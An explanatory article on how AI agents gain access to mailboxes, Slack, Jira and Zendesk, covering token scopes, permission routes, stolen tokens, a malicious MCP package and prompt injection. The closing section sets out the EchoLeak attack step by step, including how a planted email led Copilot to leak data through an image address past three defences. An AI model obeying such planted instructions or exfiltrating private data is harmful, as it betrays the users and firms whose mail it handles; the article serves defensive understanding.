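# AI agents with access to email, messaging and ticketing systems: how access is granted and what can go wrong

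## What connecting an agent to a mailbox, chat or help desk involves

An AI agent is a language model that can call software tools and take several steps towards a goal with little supervision. A chatbot without tools can suggest wording for an email, but an agent with access to the mailbox can also find the message that needs an answer and send the reply. People and companies now connect agents to email services such as Gmail and Outlook, to chat services such as Slack and Microsoft Teams, and to help desks, where support staff track each customer's problem as a numbered ticket. A connected agent can usually read some or all of what the account holder can read, and often it can also write, post and send.

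According to Axios in *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), ordinary users began in earnest at the start of 2026 to let agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code manage their calendars, handle their files and control their web browsers. The Axios reporter had been wary of giving agents that access, but within a month was using them to triage email and fill out expense reports. Scripps News, in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026), also found users praising agents for chores such as sorting inboxes full of emails and texts. However, Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, told CBS News for *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that no commercial agent had yet earned access to his email, though other specialists thought consumers could use these products with safeguards.

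Figures on agent use are less helpful than they look. *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm and investor in Anthropic, cites consumer research showing that four in ten AI users have tried an agent. Menlo also found that agents account for 80% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to hundreds of models. That figure measures how much text agents process rather than how many people use them, since one agent on a long job can get through more text than many people chatting.

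Surveys give very different figures for how many US adults use AI agents. Rijo (2026), in *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*, reported a survey of 7,675 people in which only 8% of US adults used agentic AI. SEON, a fraud prevention company, surveyed 2,026 US adults online in October 2026 and found that 68% used an agent for a personal task at least once a week, as The Paypers reported in *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents*. The most likely explanation is that many of SEON's respondents counted an ordinary chatbot as an agent. Polling by the research organisation Epoch AI and Ipsos also casts doubt on the higher figure. Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, reported that 19% of adults used any AI at least six days a week in August 2026, up from 8% in March, although near-daily use is a stricter test than weekly use.

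None of these numbers is a count of connected mailboxes, and willingness to connect one seems to lag behind general use. Of SEON's respondents, 34% would share calendar access with an agent and 32% would share nothing. Calendar access was the closest item to a mailbox among those The Paypers listed. *AI Agents Need More Than Curiosity*, in the National Law Review, also cites surveys suggesting reluctance to let agents read email. A reasonable guess is that a minority of US adults, perhaps a small one, has given an agent access to personal mail. Employers may have connected many more mailboxes on their staff's behalf.

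### One request from start to finish

An accounts manager at a firm that sells workshop equipment might use an agent as an assistant, connected to the work mailbox, team chat and help desk. A customer, Harlow Fittings, emails to complain that an invoice charges for delivery twice, and the manager asks the assistant to deal with it.

Before this could work, the manager or the firm's IT administrator had to set up a connector for each service. A connector is software that lets an agent read from or act in an outside service. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for describing tools to a model and calling them. During setup, the manager usually goes to the service's own sign-in page, which lists the access the software requests. When the manager agrees, the service issues an access token, a digital key that lets the software use the account without its password.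 The token carries one or more scopes, which are labels for the operations it permits. Reading and sending mail may require separate scopes.

Each time the connector contacts the mail service, it presents the token, and the service checks that the token's scopes cover the operation. A token that covers only reading cannot be used to send mail, whatever the model produces. But a typical scope for sending mail covers any recipient and any content, so the service will deliver a copy of the customer list to a stranger just as it will deliver a reply to Harlow.

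The model itself takes in text (and sometimes images) and produces text. A program around it supplies the manager's request, some standing instructions from the developer, and a list of tools, each with a name, a plain description and the details it needs, such as a search phrase or a recipient. To use a tool, the model produces a tool call, a short structured piece of text that names the tool and fills in those details. The program passes the call to the connector and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then runs again on the longer text, and the cycle repeats until it produces an ordinary answer instead of a call. For the Harlow query, a run might go like this:

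| Text that newly enters the model | Tool call that follows | Change in the outside world |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's instructions, the list of tools and the manager's request | Search the mailbox for recent messages from Harlow | None |
| Harlow's complaint, with older messages quoted beneath it | Open the help-desk ticket for that invoice | None |
| The ticket, including contact details and support staff's private notes | Search team chat for the order number | None |
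| A chat thread in which a warehouse colleague confirms that only one van went out, because the other driver was in hospital | Save a draft reply that offers Harlow a credit | A draft appears in the manager's mailbox |
| Confirmation that the draft exists | Send the draft | Harlow receives a promise of money in the manager's name |
| Confirmation that the message has gone | Add a note to the ticket and mark it resolved | The ticket leaves the support team's queue, and the help desk may email Harlow automatically |
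| Confirmation of the new ticket status | Post in team chat to ask finance for a credit note | A colleague may issue the credit |

By the time the agent has written a draft, a good deal of private text has entered the model, but nothing has left the firm. Sending is commonly where an approval prompt appears, which asks a person to confirm a particular action before the agent carries it out. The program pauses, shows the manager the recipient and the wording, and makes the call to send only after the manager clicks to approve it. The program enforces this pause every time, whereas a model that was only instructed to ask first might sometimes skip it. The prompt still depends on the manager reading each message carefully, and someone who approves forty replies a day may well start to skim them.

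The last row of the table is easy to overlook because a chat message doesn't itself move money. But a colleague in finance who sees one under the manager's name has good reason to act on it.

Products attach to a mailbox at different points. Menlo Ventures' *LLM-Enhanced Messaging*, which maps the market for email tools, distinguished products that connect directly to the email server, labelling mail and drafting replies in the background, from browser extensions that add tools to the webmail page. Other companies rebuild the email program itself, which gives them more control but means users have to leave Gmail or Outlook. Others make the inbox one part of a wider platform that also connects to calendars and customer records. The accounts manager's assistant belongs with these wider platforms, where text from one system can lead to an action in another. Menlo's map also sorts products by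 how much they do by default without asking the user, which varies independently of where they attach.

### Prompt injection

When the model drafts the reply to Harlow, its input contains text written by the developer, the manager, the customer, the support staff and a colleague in the warehouse. Only the developer and the manager should give it instructions. Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. CBS News explained that an attacker can leave this text in a web page, email or document that the agent will come across during a legitimate task, without breaking into an account or installing anything. Anyone who knows the accounts manager's email address can therefore put text into the model's input.

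Older software has a similar problem, which a well-built database program solves by receiving commands and customers' details through separate channels. If a customer types a command into the surname field, the program stores it as a surname. A language model receives instructions and data through one channel. The software developer Simon Willison explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models cannot reliably judge an instruction's importance by where it came from, because all the text ends up in a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. ArnoldIT's *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025) reproduces the passage.

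Developers try to restore the boundary between the user's request and a tool's result by marking where one ends and the other begins, and by training the model to give the user's words priority over anything in the result. This works much of the time, but the model learned this behavior from examples and no code enforces it. An attacker can keep sending messages to the same mailbox until one works.

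The work also makes a strict boundary hard to draw. Harlow asks in its email for a corrected invoice, and the manager wants the agent to act on that request. An agent that ignored every request in incoming mail would be useless for answering customers. The model therefore has to decide which requests the manager would endorse, with little to go on except the text and its context. A new bank account for refunds might be a routine update from Harlow's finance department or a fraud, and a human clerk would have to phone somebody to find out.

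### The lethal trifecta

Whether a successful injection leads to theft depends on what else the agent can do. Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the combination of access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could control, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can leak data without any human involvement. The attacker's text arrives in an email, the model makes calls that gather private data, and another call sends that data to someone who should not have it. Security specialists call this last step exfiltration.

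Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents data theft. An agent without access to private data has nothing worth stealing, and an attacker can't reach the model if it reads no untrusted content. If the agent can't communicate externally, even a successful injection can't send private data out.

A mailbox with sending switched on gives an agent private data, untrusted input and a way to send data out, all through a single connector. The archive holds years of contracts, invoices and personal messages, often along with password-reset emails from other services. Any stranger can send text to the inbox, and the agent can send email to any address. Bowley's *Does the "lethal trifecta" kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* restates Willison's idea for lay readers with business examples: customer records and invoices are the private data, emails from customers and documents from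 suppliers are the untrusted input, and email is the way out. Bowley thinks people underrate how far this combination restricts what agents can do.

Switching off an agent's ability to send email helps, but data may still get out because the risk depends on everything the agent can access. The accounts manager's assistant, for example, could lose the ability to send email and still reach outsiders through a help desk that emails customers whenever a ticket changes. Adding connectors can also complete the risky combination of capabilities by accident. A firm might connect a private document store and, days later, a public web-form inbox, each fairly harmless on its own.

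The trifecta describes only data theft, but an injection can do other harm. Removing an agent's outward channels protects the secrecy of the data but does little for its accuracy. An injection can still make the agent delete messages, close a ticket that should stay open, or give the manager a false summary of what Harlow wrote.

### Attack, error and unintended disclosure

Much can also go wrong without an attacker. In a SEON survey reported by The Paypers, the two most common fraud worries tied at 20% each: a scammer gaining access to the agent or the user's accounts, and the agent sharing personal or financial information without permission. A scammer could cause the second, but so could a badly judged reply from the agent.

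An attack is a deliberate attempt to cause harm. For example, someone posing as a customer might write to the accounts manager with a message that steers the agent into sending out Harlow's records. Attackers adapt, so a low failure rate on ordinary mail is weak evidence of how well the agent will resist them.

The agent can make mistakes even when nobody is working against the manager. It might address the reply to Harlow Filtration, the next entry in the address book, or promise a credit that the firm does not owe. Some mistakes come from an ambiguous request. "Deal with it" might authorise a refund or only mean finding out what happened, and an agent that interprets the phrase broadly will do more than the manager intended. Kovetz expressed concern to CBS News about both outside attacks and agents going beyond the scope of what people tell them to do.

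An agent can disclose private information while otherwise doing its job properly. When Harlow asked why the firm had charged for a second delivery that never came, the agent found the answer in a chat thread and replied that the driver was in hospital. The reply was accurate, went to the right address and satisfied the customer, but the driver had told colleagues about the hospital stay and never agreed that customers should know. An approval prompt may not catch this, because the manager is checking the credit and the tone, and the sentence about the driver is true.

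These causes can look the same from outside the firm. If a stranger receives Harlow's price list, the agent may have followed a planted instruction, used a wrong address, or quoted too much of an old thread in a reply. The manager can find out which happened only from a record of the model's input text and tool calls.

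## The routes by which access is granted, and what each permits

An agent can reach a mailbox, chat workspace or help desk in four ways. It can use a token that one person approved for their own account, or one that an administrator approved for a whole organisation. It can also operate a computer or browser where somebody has already signed in, or have its own account. An event trigger, which starts the agent when a message arrives, gives no access by itself, but it lets a stranger decide when the agent runs. The route determines whose name the agent acts under and how much it can reach. It also affects what the logs record and how the agent's access can be revoked.

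### Delegated permission on a user's account

The accounts manager's assistant uses delegated permission, meaning it acts on behalf of a signed-in user. The token's scopes limit which operations it can perform, and the manager's own rights limit which material it can reach. Microsoft gives the example of an app that holds the permission Files.Read.All on behalf of a user called Tom. Despite the word "All", the app can read only files Tom can already open, such as those he created or a colleague shared with his team.

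In most offices, limiting an agent to its user's own access rights restricts it only loosely, because employees can usually open many files and channels they never look at. An agent that searches on their behalf may find things they did not know they could see.

Scopes vary a good deal in what they allow, and their names can mislead. Google defines these for Gmail, leaving aside a common prefix that begins most of them:

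| Scope | Read messages | Write drafts | Send | Other powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gmail.readonly | Yes | No | No | Views settings |
| gmail.metadata | Labels and headers, no message text | No | No | None |
| gmail.send | No | No | Yes | None |
| gmail.compose | Drafts only | Yes | Yes | None |
| gmail.insert | No | No | No | Adds messages directly to the mailbox |
| gmail.modify | Yes | Yes | Yes | Everything except permanent deletion that skips the trash |
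| gmail.labels | No | No | No | Sees and edits labels |
| gmail.settings.basic | No | No | No | Changes settings and filters |
| gmail.settings.sharing | No | No | No | Changes who can manage the mail; administrators only |
| The full-access scope, written as Gmail's own web address | Yes | Yes | Yes | Immediate permanent deletion |

Google has four more scopes for add-ons, which are small tools that appear beside a message: gmail.addons.current.action.compose, gmail.addons.current.message.action, gmail.addons.current.message.metadata and gmail.addons.current.message.readonly. They work only while the user is running the add-on, so they don't suit an agent that runs unattended.

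A connector that holds only the gmail.send scope can send mail to anyone but cannot read or search the mailbox, even to see replies. That is enough for a program that sends receipts, but not for an assistant that answers complaints, which has to read them first.

The gmail.compose scope, which Google describes as "Manage drafts and send emails", permits sending as well as drafting, though a user might assume it covers only drafts. None of Gmail's scopes lets an agent write drafts without also letting it send. A "drafts only" Gmail assistant therefore depends on its connector to enforce the limit, by giving the model a tool for saving drafts and no tool for sending. This limit is fairly strong while it lasts, because a planted instruction cannot make the model call a tool that doesn't exist. But the token still permits sending, and the company that runs the connector can add a sending tool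 at any time.

Microsoft divides the same operations differently. Its Mail.ReadWrite permission lets an app create, read, update and delete email but not send it, according to Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online*. Sending requires a separate permission, Mail.Send. An Outlook assistant with only Mail.ReadWrite cannot send a draft, even if its connector submits a send request.

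Claude's Gmail connector has changed in this way. In December 2025, Anthropic's *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar Integrations* listed creating and modifying email as unsupported. By July 2026, Claude could save drafts. A blog post from Fyxer, which sells its own email assistant, pointed out that Google's consent screen already mentioned permission to send, although Anthropic had not enabled sending. In August, 9to5Google's *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* reported that Claude could send replies itself. A user whose token already covered sending had already given the consent Google required.

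The Gmail connector can now send, reply to and forward email, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*. By default, the user must approve each action. In Auto mode, the connector can do these things without approval unless an automated check flags the action, and Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky ones. Another Anthropic help page still described the connector as read-only in December 2026. The tool list in *Gmail*, Anthropic's directory entry for the connector, is a better guide and includes send_message, reply, forward and create_filter.

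ChatGPT asks for broad access to Gmail from the outset. OpenAI's *适用于 ChatGPT 的 Google 应用*, the Chinese edition of a help page on Google data, lists a single Gmail scope, gmail.modify, and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026) reported the same. Someone who only wants summaries of incoming mail must therefore also let ChatGPT send mail. Users must approve every permission that their chosen apps request, according to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*, so they can limit access only by choosing fewer apps. Notebookcheck also reported that since 28 August 2026 users on supported plans have been able to connect several Google accounts at once, so private and work mail can enter the same conversation.

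OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* lists Mail.Read, Mail.ReadWrite and Mail.Send among the permissions ChatGPT requests for Outlook. It also lists a version of each ending in "Shared", which extends the access to mailboxes that other people share with the user, such as an accounts department's common address. The user's existing Microsoft rights determine whether the agent's message is sent as that shared mailbox or on its behalf. The offline_access permission, also on the list, lets a connector renew its access while the user is away.

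Some connectors have no scopes to limit their access. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, the iCloud Mail plugin signs in with an app-specific password, a code that Apple generates for one piece of software. This password allows both reading and sending mail, so the plugin itself must enforce any finer limit.

When an agent sends mail under delegated permission, the recipient sees a message from the manager. The service's audit log records the manager as the user and, on many business accounts, also identifies the app that made the request. The log does not record which text led the model to make the request. A person with an ordinary personal account can usually check only a sent folder and a list of connected apps.

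The manager can end access in the assistant's settings or by deleting the connection in the Google account. Disconnecting stops future access, but OpenAI warns that it does not automatically delete existing conversations or saved memories, which may quote the mail. Changes to the mailbox also remain, so if the agent created a filter that archives certain messages, the filter keeps archiving them until somebody removes it.

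### Slack, Jira and Zendesk

Slack issues bot tokens and user tokens, which act under different identities. A bot token belongs to an app installed in the workspace. The app appears as a member with its own name, and people add it to channels. The `channels:history` scope lets it read messages in public channels it has joined, while `groups:history` covers private channels and `im:history` covers direct messages with the app. The `chat:write` scope lets it post under its own name.

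An agent with a user token acts as the person who approved it. The same history scopes let it read the conversations that person can see, including private channels and direct messages, and it can post under their name. Searching across a workspace has traditionally required a user token, which is one reason assistants request one.

In the Harlow example, an assistant with the manager's user token could find the thread about the driver's hospital stay, and the warehouse staff would see no sign that an agent was reading it. If the assistant had a bot token, someone would first have to add the app to the channel, and members could then see it in the member list. Either kind of token lasts until someone revokes it, unless the app's developer has turned on expiry.

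Jira, Atlassian's system for tracking work as numbered issues, uses delegated access when a person connects an agent through Atlassian's sign-in page. The scope read:jira-work lets the agent read and search projects and issues, and write:jira-work lets it create and edit issues and add comments. The agent cannot open a project that the person cannot open. An app that an administrator installs on a Jira site has its own user instead, much like a Slack bot, and each project's settings determine what it can see.

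Zendesk, a help-desk system, has broad scopes called read and write and narrower ones such as tickets:read and tickets:write. The tickets:write scope covers both private notes, which only staff can see, and public replies, which usually reach the customer by email. A firm that wants an agent to write only private notes must rely on the connector to block public replies, as with drafts in Gmail. Zendesk's API tokens, which administrators create for software, give much wider access. A program that holds one can act as any user in the account by supplying that user's email address, so a single leaked token can expose the whole help desk.

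### The provider's grant and the product's own setting

Google, Microsoft or Slack enforces the scopes on a token. The assistant product has its own settings, which determine which tools the model can call and when the program stops to ask for approval. ChatGPT's settings, for example, range from "Always ask" through "Allow read actions" and "Allow low-risk actions" to "Allow all actions", which is available only for some apps and accounts. OpenAI says these settings "do not grant an app new access", and its *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that changing a setting leaves the access already granted to the provider account in place.

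The token usually permits more than the product's setting does. If the manager chooses "Always ask" and the connector's token has the gmail.modify scope, ChatGPT will ask for approval before the agent sends anything, but Google would deliver the message without that approval. The approval prompt protects against the model's mistakes and planted instructions, but not against someone who steals the token, because they can send mail without going through ChatGPT.

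If the product allows an action that the token does not cover, the action fails. OpenAI warns in its guidance for Google apps that users may then see permission errors when they connect or try the action, and that some sign-in attempts fail before ChatGPT can identify the scope Google blocked. The administrator can approve the missing scope or disable the action that needs it. Both stop the complaints equally quickly, but an administrator with many colleagues who cannot connect is probably more tempted to approve the scope.

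A company may have different administrators for Microsoft and ChatGPT. OpenAI tells them to coordinate, since a Microsoft administrator's approval does not enable ChatGPT's actions. A ChatGPT administrator can switch off some optional permissions beforehand, but on Microsoft's confirmation screen the Microsoft administrator can only accept or cancel the whole request.

ChatGPT administrators also choose what happens when OpenAI adds new actions. OpenAI notes that, in apps that support action controls, a provider's approval of a scope does not automatically make new actions available. But for Outlook, administrators can choose "Enable all new actions". If they do, and the agent has a token with broad permissions, a product update could give it a new ability without anyone consenting again.

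Restrictions on an agent's live actions may not cover synced copies of the data. OpenAI warns that controls on what an app can do directly do not necessarily restrict what ChatGPT retrieves from synced data. If an administrator had already set up syncing, a firm that blocks the agent from searching a mailbox directly might still find older mail in the agent's answers.

### Application permission across an organisation

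A program with application permission acts under its own identity, with no user signed in. A firm might use this for an agent that sorts every incoming message overnight. In Microsoft's system, only an administrator with one of two senior roles can consent to it. The program is then no longer limited to what a signed-in user can access, so an app with Files.Read.All as an application permission can read any file in the organisation.

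Delegated and application permissions have the same names, so an administrator has to check the type too. Delegated Mail.Send lets a program send from the signed-in user's mailbox. The application version lets it send from any mailbox, as Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use RBAC for Applications to Control App Use of the Mail.Send Permission* explains. With that permission, an agent set up to send invoice reminders could send a message as the chief executive. Mail.Read as an application permission likewise lets a program read every mailbox.

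Google's counterpart is domain-wide delegation, in which an administrator authorises a service account (a login for software) to act as users across the organisation. Anthropic's setup form for one of its workplace connectors has an optional "Subject" field for the email address of the user to impersonate. The connector can act as that user even if they have never seen a consent screen.

Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, can narrow application permission to chosen mailboxes. The feature is called role-based access control for applications, and an administrator sets it up in three main steps:

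1. Register the app in Exchange, using the identifiers it already has in Entra, Microsoft's directory of users and apps.
2. Define a scope of mailboxes, for example those with a particular department code. (Microsoft's word here means a set of mailboxes, unlike the scopes on a token.)
3. Assign the app a role over those mailboxes, such as "Application Mail.Read" or "Application Mail.Send".

Another role, "Application Mail.ReadBasic", excludes message bodies and attachments and would be enough for an agent that sorts mail by sender. Office 365 for IT Pros describes a script that emails reports on the health of a firm's Microsoft services. The script's app has no Mail.Send permission in Entra. Exchange gives it the sending role for one mailbox, so a fault in the script cannot send mail from anyone else's.

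The narrowing fails if an administrator leaves an older, organisation-wide grant in place. Microsoft adds the permissions from Entra and Exchange together, so an app with Mail.Read for everyone in Entra and Mail.Read for ten mailboxes in Exchange can still read everyone's mail. The error is hard to spot because Exchange's test command leaves out permissions from Entra, so it can report that a mailbox is out of the app's reach when the app can read it.

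Changes also take between 30 minutes and two hours to take effect, according to Microsoft, with the longer wait for apps in active use. Office 365 for IT Pros describes a new role as effective immediately, but an administrator trying to stop a misbehaving agent should plan around Microsoft's figures. The test command skips the delay, so it may show the new limits before Exchange enforces them. The feature dates from December 2022, but Office 365 for IT Pros finds that many scripts still use Mail.Send without restriction, possibly because their developers don't know they can limit it.

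When an agent uses application permission, the logs identify the program, since no user took part. If fifty employees use the same agent, the firm needs the agent's own records to find out who asked for a particular message. An administrator ends the access by removing the program's permissions, in both Entra and Exchange if it has them in both. The agent keeps working when the employee who set it up changes a password or leaves the firm.

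### Control of a device or browser

An agent can also use a computer much as a person does, by reading the screen and operating the mouse and keyboard. If the manager is signed in to webmail, the agent can open the inbox in the same browser and click "Send". The mail service has not issued the agent a token, so no scopes limit what it can do. The agent can reach everything the signed-in session can, including settings pages that a mail connector might not use. It may also be able to reach a bank's website open in another tab.

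This route matters most for services that have no consent screen for outside software, such as Apple's Messages, which agents reach through the user's own Mac.

The service's logs generally show the manager using their own device, so activity through this route is the hardest to reconstruct afterwards. Any useful record has to come from the agent or the computer. Deleting connected apps in the Google account does not end this kind of access. The manager has to stop or uninstall the agent, and should sign out of the account's active sessions if someone may have misused them. A separate browser profile, signed in only to the service the agent needs, would considerably reduce what the agent can reach.

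Some products combine a token with a browser session. When Claude edits a Google document live, it changes the file through a connector and displays it in a pane beside the chat using the browser's signed-in Google session. If the connector and the session belong to different accounts, Anthropic says, Claude points out the difference and offers to switch.

### An agent's own account

A firm can instead give the agent a mailbox or login in its own name, such as an address for invoice queries. The agent starts with an empty archive and receives only what people send to or share with it. Colleagues and customers can see that they are dealing with the agent, and the logs show its actions separately from any employee's. An administrator can end the agent's access by disabling that account, without affecting anyone else's access.

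Microsoft also blocks some high-risk permissions for all agent identities in its directory, and an administrator who requests one of these permissions gets an error.

Giving an agent its own inbox also gives strangers a new address to write to. *Anyone can email your agent (MachineMail)* (Neely, 2026) describes the launch of a service that gives agents real inboxes, which they can use to sign up for other services, receive codes and reply to anyone. The service treats each incoming message as untrusted and scores it for hostile intent before the agent reads it. Neely takes that precaution as an admission that an agent's inbox is open to hostile messages.

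An agent's own account can also accumulate access over time. If the firm adds it to the finance folder for one task and the customer database for another, anyone who can give the agent work may be able to obtain material from both. The same problem arises with agents that a whole team shares in a chat channel. Neely contrasts shared agent accounts with AgentKit, a product that runs each tool call as the person who granted the access. Logged actions can then be traced to a person, and a junior employee cannot use the agent to get material that only a director may see.

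### Event triggers

In the Harlow example, the agent did nothing until the manager asked for help. With an event trigger, Harlow's email could start the agent without a request from the manager. ChatGPT offers tasks that run when a new Gmail message or Slack channel message arrives, or when there is activity on a proposed code change in GitHub. Such a task uses the connected account of the person who set it up and can do only what the existing permissions allow.

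Setting up a trigger for an agent usually means giving it permission to read. Okta's *Scopes for Gmail connector cards*, a reference for its automation software, lists gmail.readonly as required for Gmail events. A user who sets up an agent only to send automatic acknowledgements may therefore also be giving it read access to the whole mailbox.

ChatGPT lets the user restrict a Gmail task by sender or subject. Restricting by sender keeps out most strangers, but restricting by subject is much less effective, because an attacker can write any subject line and can guess that an accounts department responds to the word "invoice".

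If an action needs approval, the task pauses until the user reviews it. Otherwise, an outsider's message can trigger a run that sends an email without anyone reviewing it. The mail service's log will show ordinary requests under the user's name, possibly at odd hours, but not the message that triggered them.

Pausing or deleting the task stops it from processing new messages, but the Gmail connection remains, and the agent can use it in other conversations until the user disconnects it.

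### Agents that nobody uses any more

An agent that has stopped running can keep its access for years. Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks and found that about 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not in 180 days (Help Net Security, *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, 2026). The 180-day figure is better evidence of neglect, because an agent that prepares a quarterly report could be counted as dormant at 60 days but not at 180.

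Arrakis sells security for agents and studied its own customers, so the percentages may not hold for companies in general. Its chief executive, Tal Baron, says unused agents are not removed because in most companies nobody is responsible for them, and that explanation is still plausible.

About a quarter of the dormant agents Arrakis found could still be started from outside the organisation through an unsigned webhook. A webhook is a web address that one service contacts to notify another of an event, and a signature lets the receiver check who sent the notice. Without a signature, anyone who learns the address may be able to start the agent, which then runs with all its old permissions. Among all the agents in the study, 22.9% had at least one trigger with a similar weakness. Another 2026 finding, relevant to theft, is that 19% used keys or tokens that never expire and were stored in the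 agent's own configuration.

### Stolen tokens and dishonest connectors

Because a token usually works for whoever holds it, a thief can use it without entering a password, completing a second sign-in step or deceiving a model. The thief can then do whatever the token's scopes allow until it expires or someone revokes it.

The thefts from Salesloft Drift in August 2025 followed this pattern. Drift, a chatbot that companies put on their websites, held tokens for its customers' other systems, including Salesforce, where many firms keep customer records and support cases. According to the law firm McDermott's client alert, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, Salesloft confirmed that intruders had entered its development platform between March and June 2025 and stolen tokens.

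*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a report for Google by Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), describes how, from 8 August until at least 18 August, the attacker exported large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce systems and searched it for passwords and access keys. On 9 August the attacker also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. These tokens gave access only to accounts that their owners had connected to Drift, not to other accounts in the same organisations. The attacker did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce's core platform, and Google itself was not breached.

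The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, published a detailed account. The attacker entered its Salesforce system on 12 August with the Salesloft integration's credential and spent several days counting records and studying how the support team worked. On 17 August the attacker copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare's staff reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs. They found 104 Cloudflare API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, and they saw no suspicious use of the tokens.

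Salesloft cut Drift's connections to Salesforce on 20 August, three days after the data was copied, and Cloudflare learned on 23 August that it was a victim. For email, Google revoked the stolen tokens itself. Astrix (2025), a security company, advised administrators to check their token and Gmail logs for earlier activity, since revoking access could not undo any reading that had already happened.

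A malicious connector can be hard to notice because it still works as expected. In September 2025 somebody published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of code. It let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial mail-sending service that was not involved. According to Koi, the security company that reported the package, its first 15 versions worked as described. Version 1.0.16 added a single line that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to an outside address.

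The model could not detect this, because the connector added the hidden recipient after the model had supplied a recipient, a subject and a message. The code published in Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) shows that the confirmation returned to the agent included only the intended recipient and the subject. An approval prompt that showed what the model had written would also have looked normal. The extra copy would have been visible in the mail service's logs, where both Koi and Postmark told users to look.

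Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day were going astray, but this was a guess. It assumed 1,500 downloads a week, of which perhaps a fifth were in active use, at organisations each sending 10 to 50 emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* put total downloads at about 1,643. Automated systems also download npm packages, so the number of people affected may have been far smaller. Snyk dates the first version to 15 September and the last to 17 September, so the developer built up the package's clean record in about two days, less time than Koi's account implies.

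The package was gone from npm by 25 September, but copies already on users' machines kept running. Users had to uninstall the connector and replace the keys it had held and any passwords sent by email.

The postmark-mcp package stole the outgoing mail it handled. A malicious connector with a gmail.modify token could read the whole archive, even while the agent was idle, because the connector holds the token and can use it without the model.

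### The routes compared

| Route | Identity used | What the agent can reach | What the logs show | How to end the access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated permission | The signed-in user | Whatever the token's scopes and the user's own rights both allow | The user, and often the app; recipients see only the user | Disconnect in the assistant's settings or delete the connection at the provider |
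| Application permission | The program itself, though mail can go out in any user's name | Every mailbox in the organisation, unless an administrator narrows it | The program, without the person who made the request | An administrator removes every grant; at Microsoft, changes in Exchange can take up to two hours |
| Control of a device or browser | Whoever is signed in | Anything the open session can do, with no scopes | Ordinary activity by the user | Stop or remove the agent and sign out of active sessions |
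| Agent's own account | The agent | What people send to it or share with it | The agent, separately from staff | Disable the account |
| Event trigger | The identity of the underlying route | The same as the underlying route, usually including permission to read incoming messages | Requests with no sign of what started them, unless the assistant keeps its own record | Pause or delete the task, then disconnect the account as well |

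## Attacks that arrive by email

An outsider can put text in front of the accounts manager's assistant by emailing the manager, whose address the firm prints on every invoice. Team chat is harder to reach because someone must first let the outsider into the workspace, but a public help-desk form is about as open as an inbox.

Spam filters catch some hostile mail, but they mostly look for forged senders, dangerous attachments and links to known bad sites. An attack on an agent may contain none of these. Reddy and Gujral (2025) assume in *EchoLeak* that the attacker's email is plain text without malware and that the company's filters let it through.

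The attack can work even if the manager never opens the message, because many assistants search the mailbox to answer questions. An email that has sat unread for weeks can enter the model's input when someone asks about a related subject. Formatting can also hide part of a message from a human reader while leaving it in the text the model receives.

According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, a Menlo Ventures report found that 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email, more than had connected a browser, messaging apps or a calendar. The figure is probably 36% of agent users rather than of all consumers, since most AI users in another Menlo report had never tried an agent.

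### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and Teams chats for relevant passages and adding them to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research arm of the security company Aim Security, privately showed Microsoft how an outsider could use this search to steal data. The vulnerability, commonly known as EchoLeak, is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws.

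The finders published their own account, Ravia's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025). Together with Reddy and Gujral's analysis, it gives this sequence:

1. The attacker emails an employee from any outside address. The message reads like ordinary business text but contains instructions that Copilot might follow.
2. The message waits in the mailbox. The employee need not open it.
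3. Later, the employee asks Copilot about something unrelated to the attacker, such as the firm's leave policy. Copilot searches for relevant material and retrieves the attacker's email, which mentions that subject.
4. The model's input now holds the attacker's text alongside private material, including the conversation so far and any internal documents Copilot has fetched. The model follows the attacker's instructions and picks out something sensitive.
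5. Copilot's answer includes an image, and the web address of that image contains the sensitive text.
6. The employee's browser requests the image as it displays the answer. The request carries the address, and the private text in it, to the attacker's server.

The last step works because whoever runs a web server can see the full address of everything browsers request from it, whether or not an image comes back. Copilot could not send email on its own, as Reddy and Gujral point out, so an administrator might reasonably have thought it had no way to communicate with outsiders.

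The attack got past three of Microsoft's defences. A classifier that checked incoming text for injected instructions missed the email. Ravia considers this kind of detection inherently difficult, because instructions aimed at a model can look just like instructions aimed at the employee. A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers recognised only some ways of writing a link. The Copilot page could load images only from approved sites, but these included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch a page from any address. The browser contacted that service, and Microsoft's server passed the data to the attacker.

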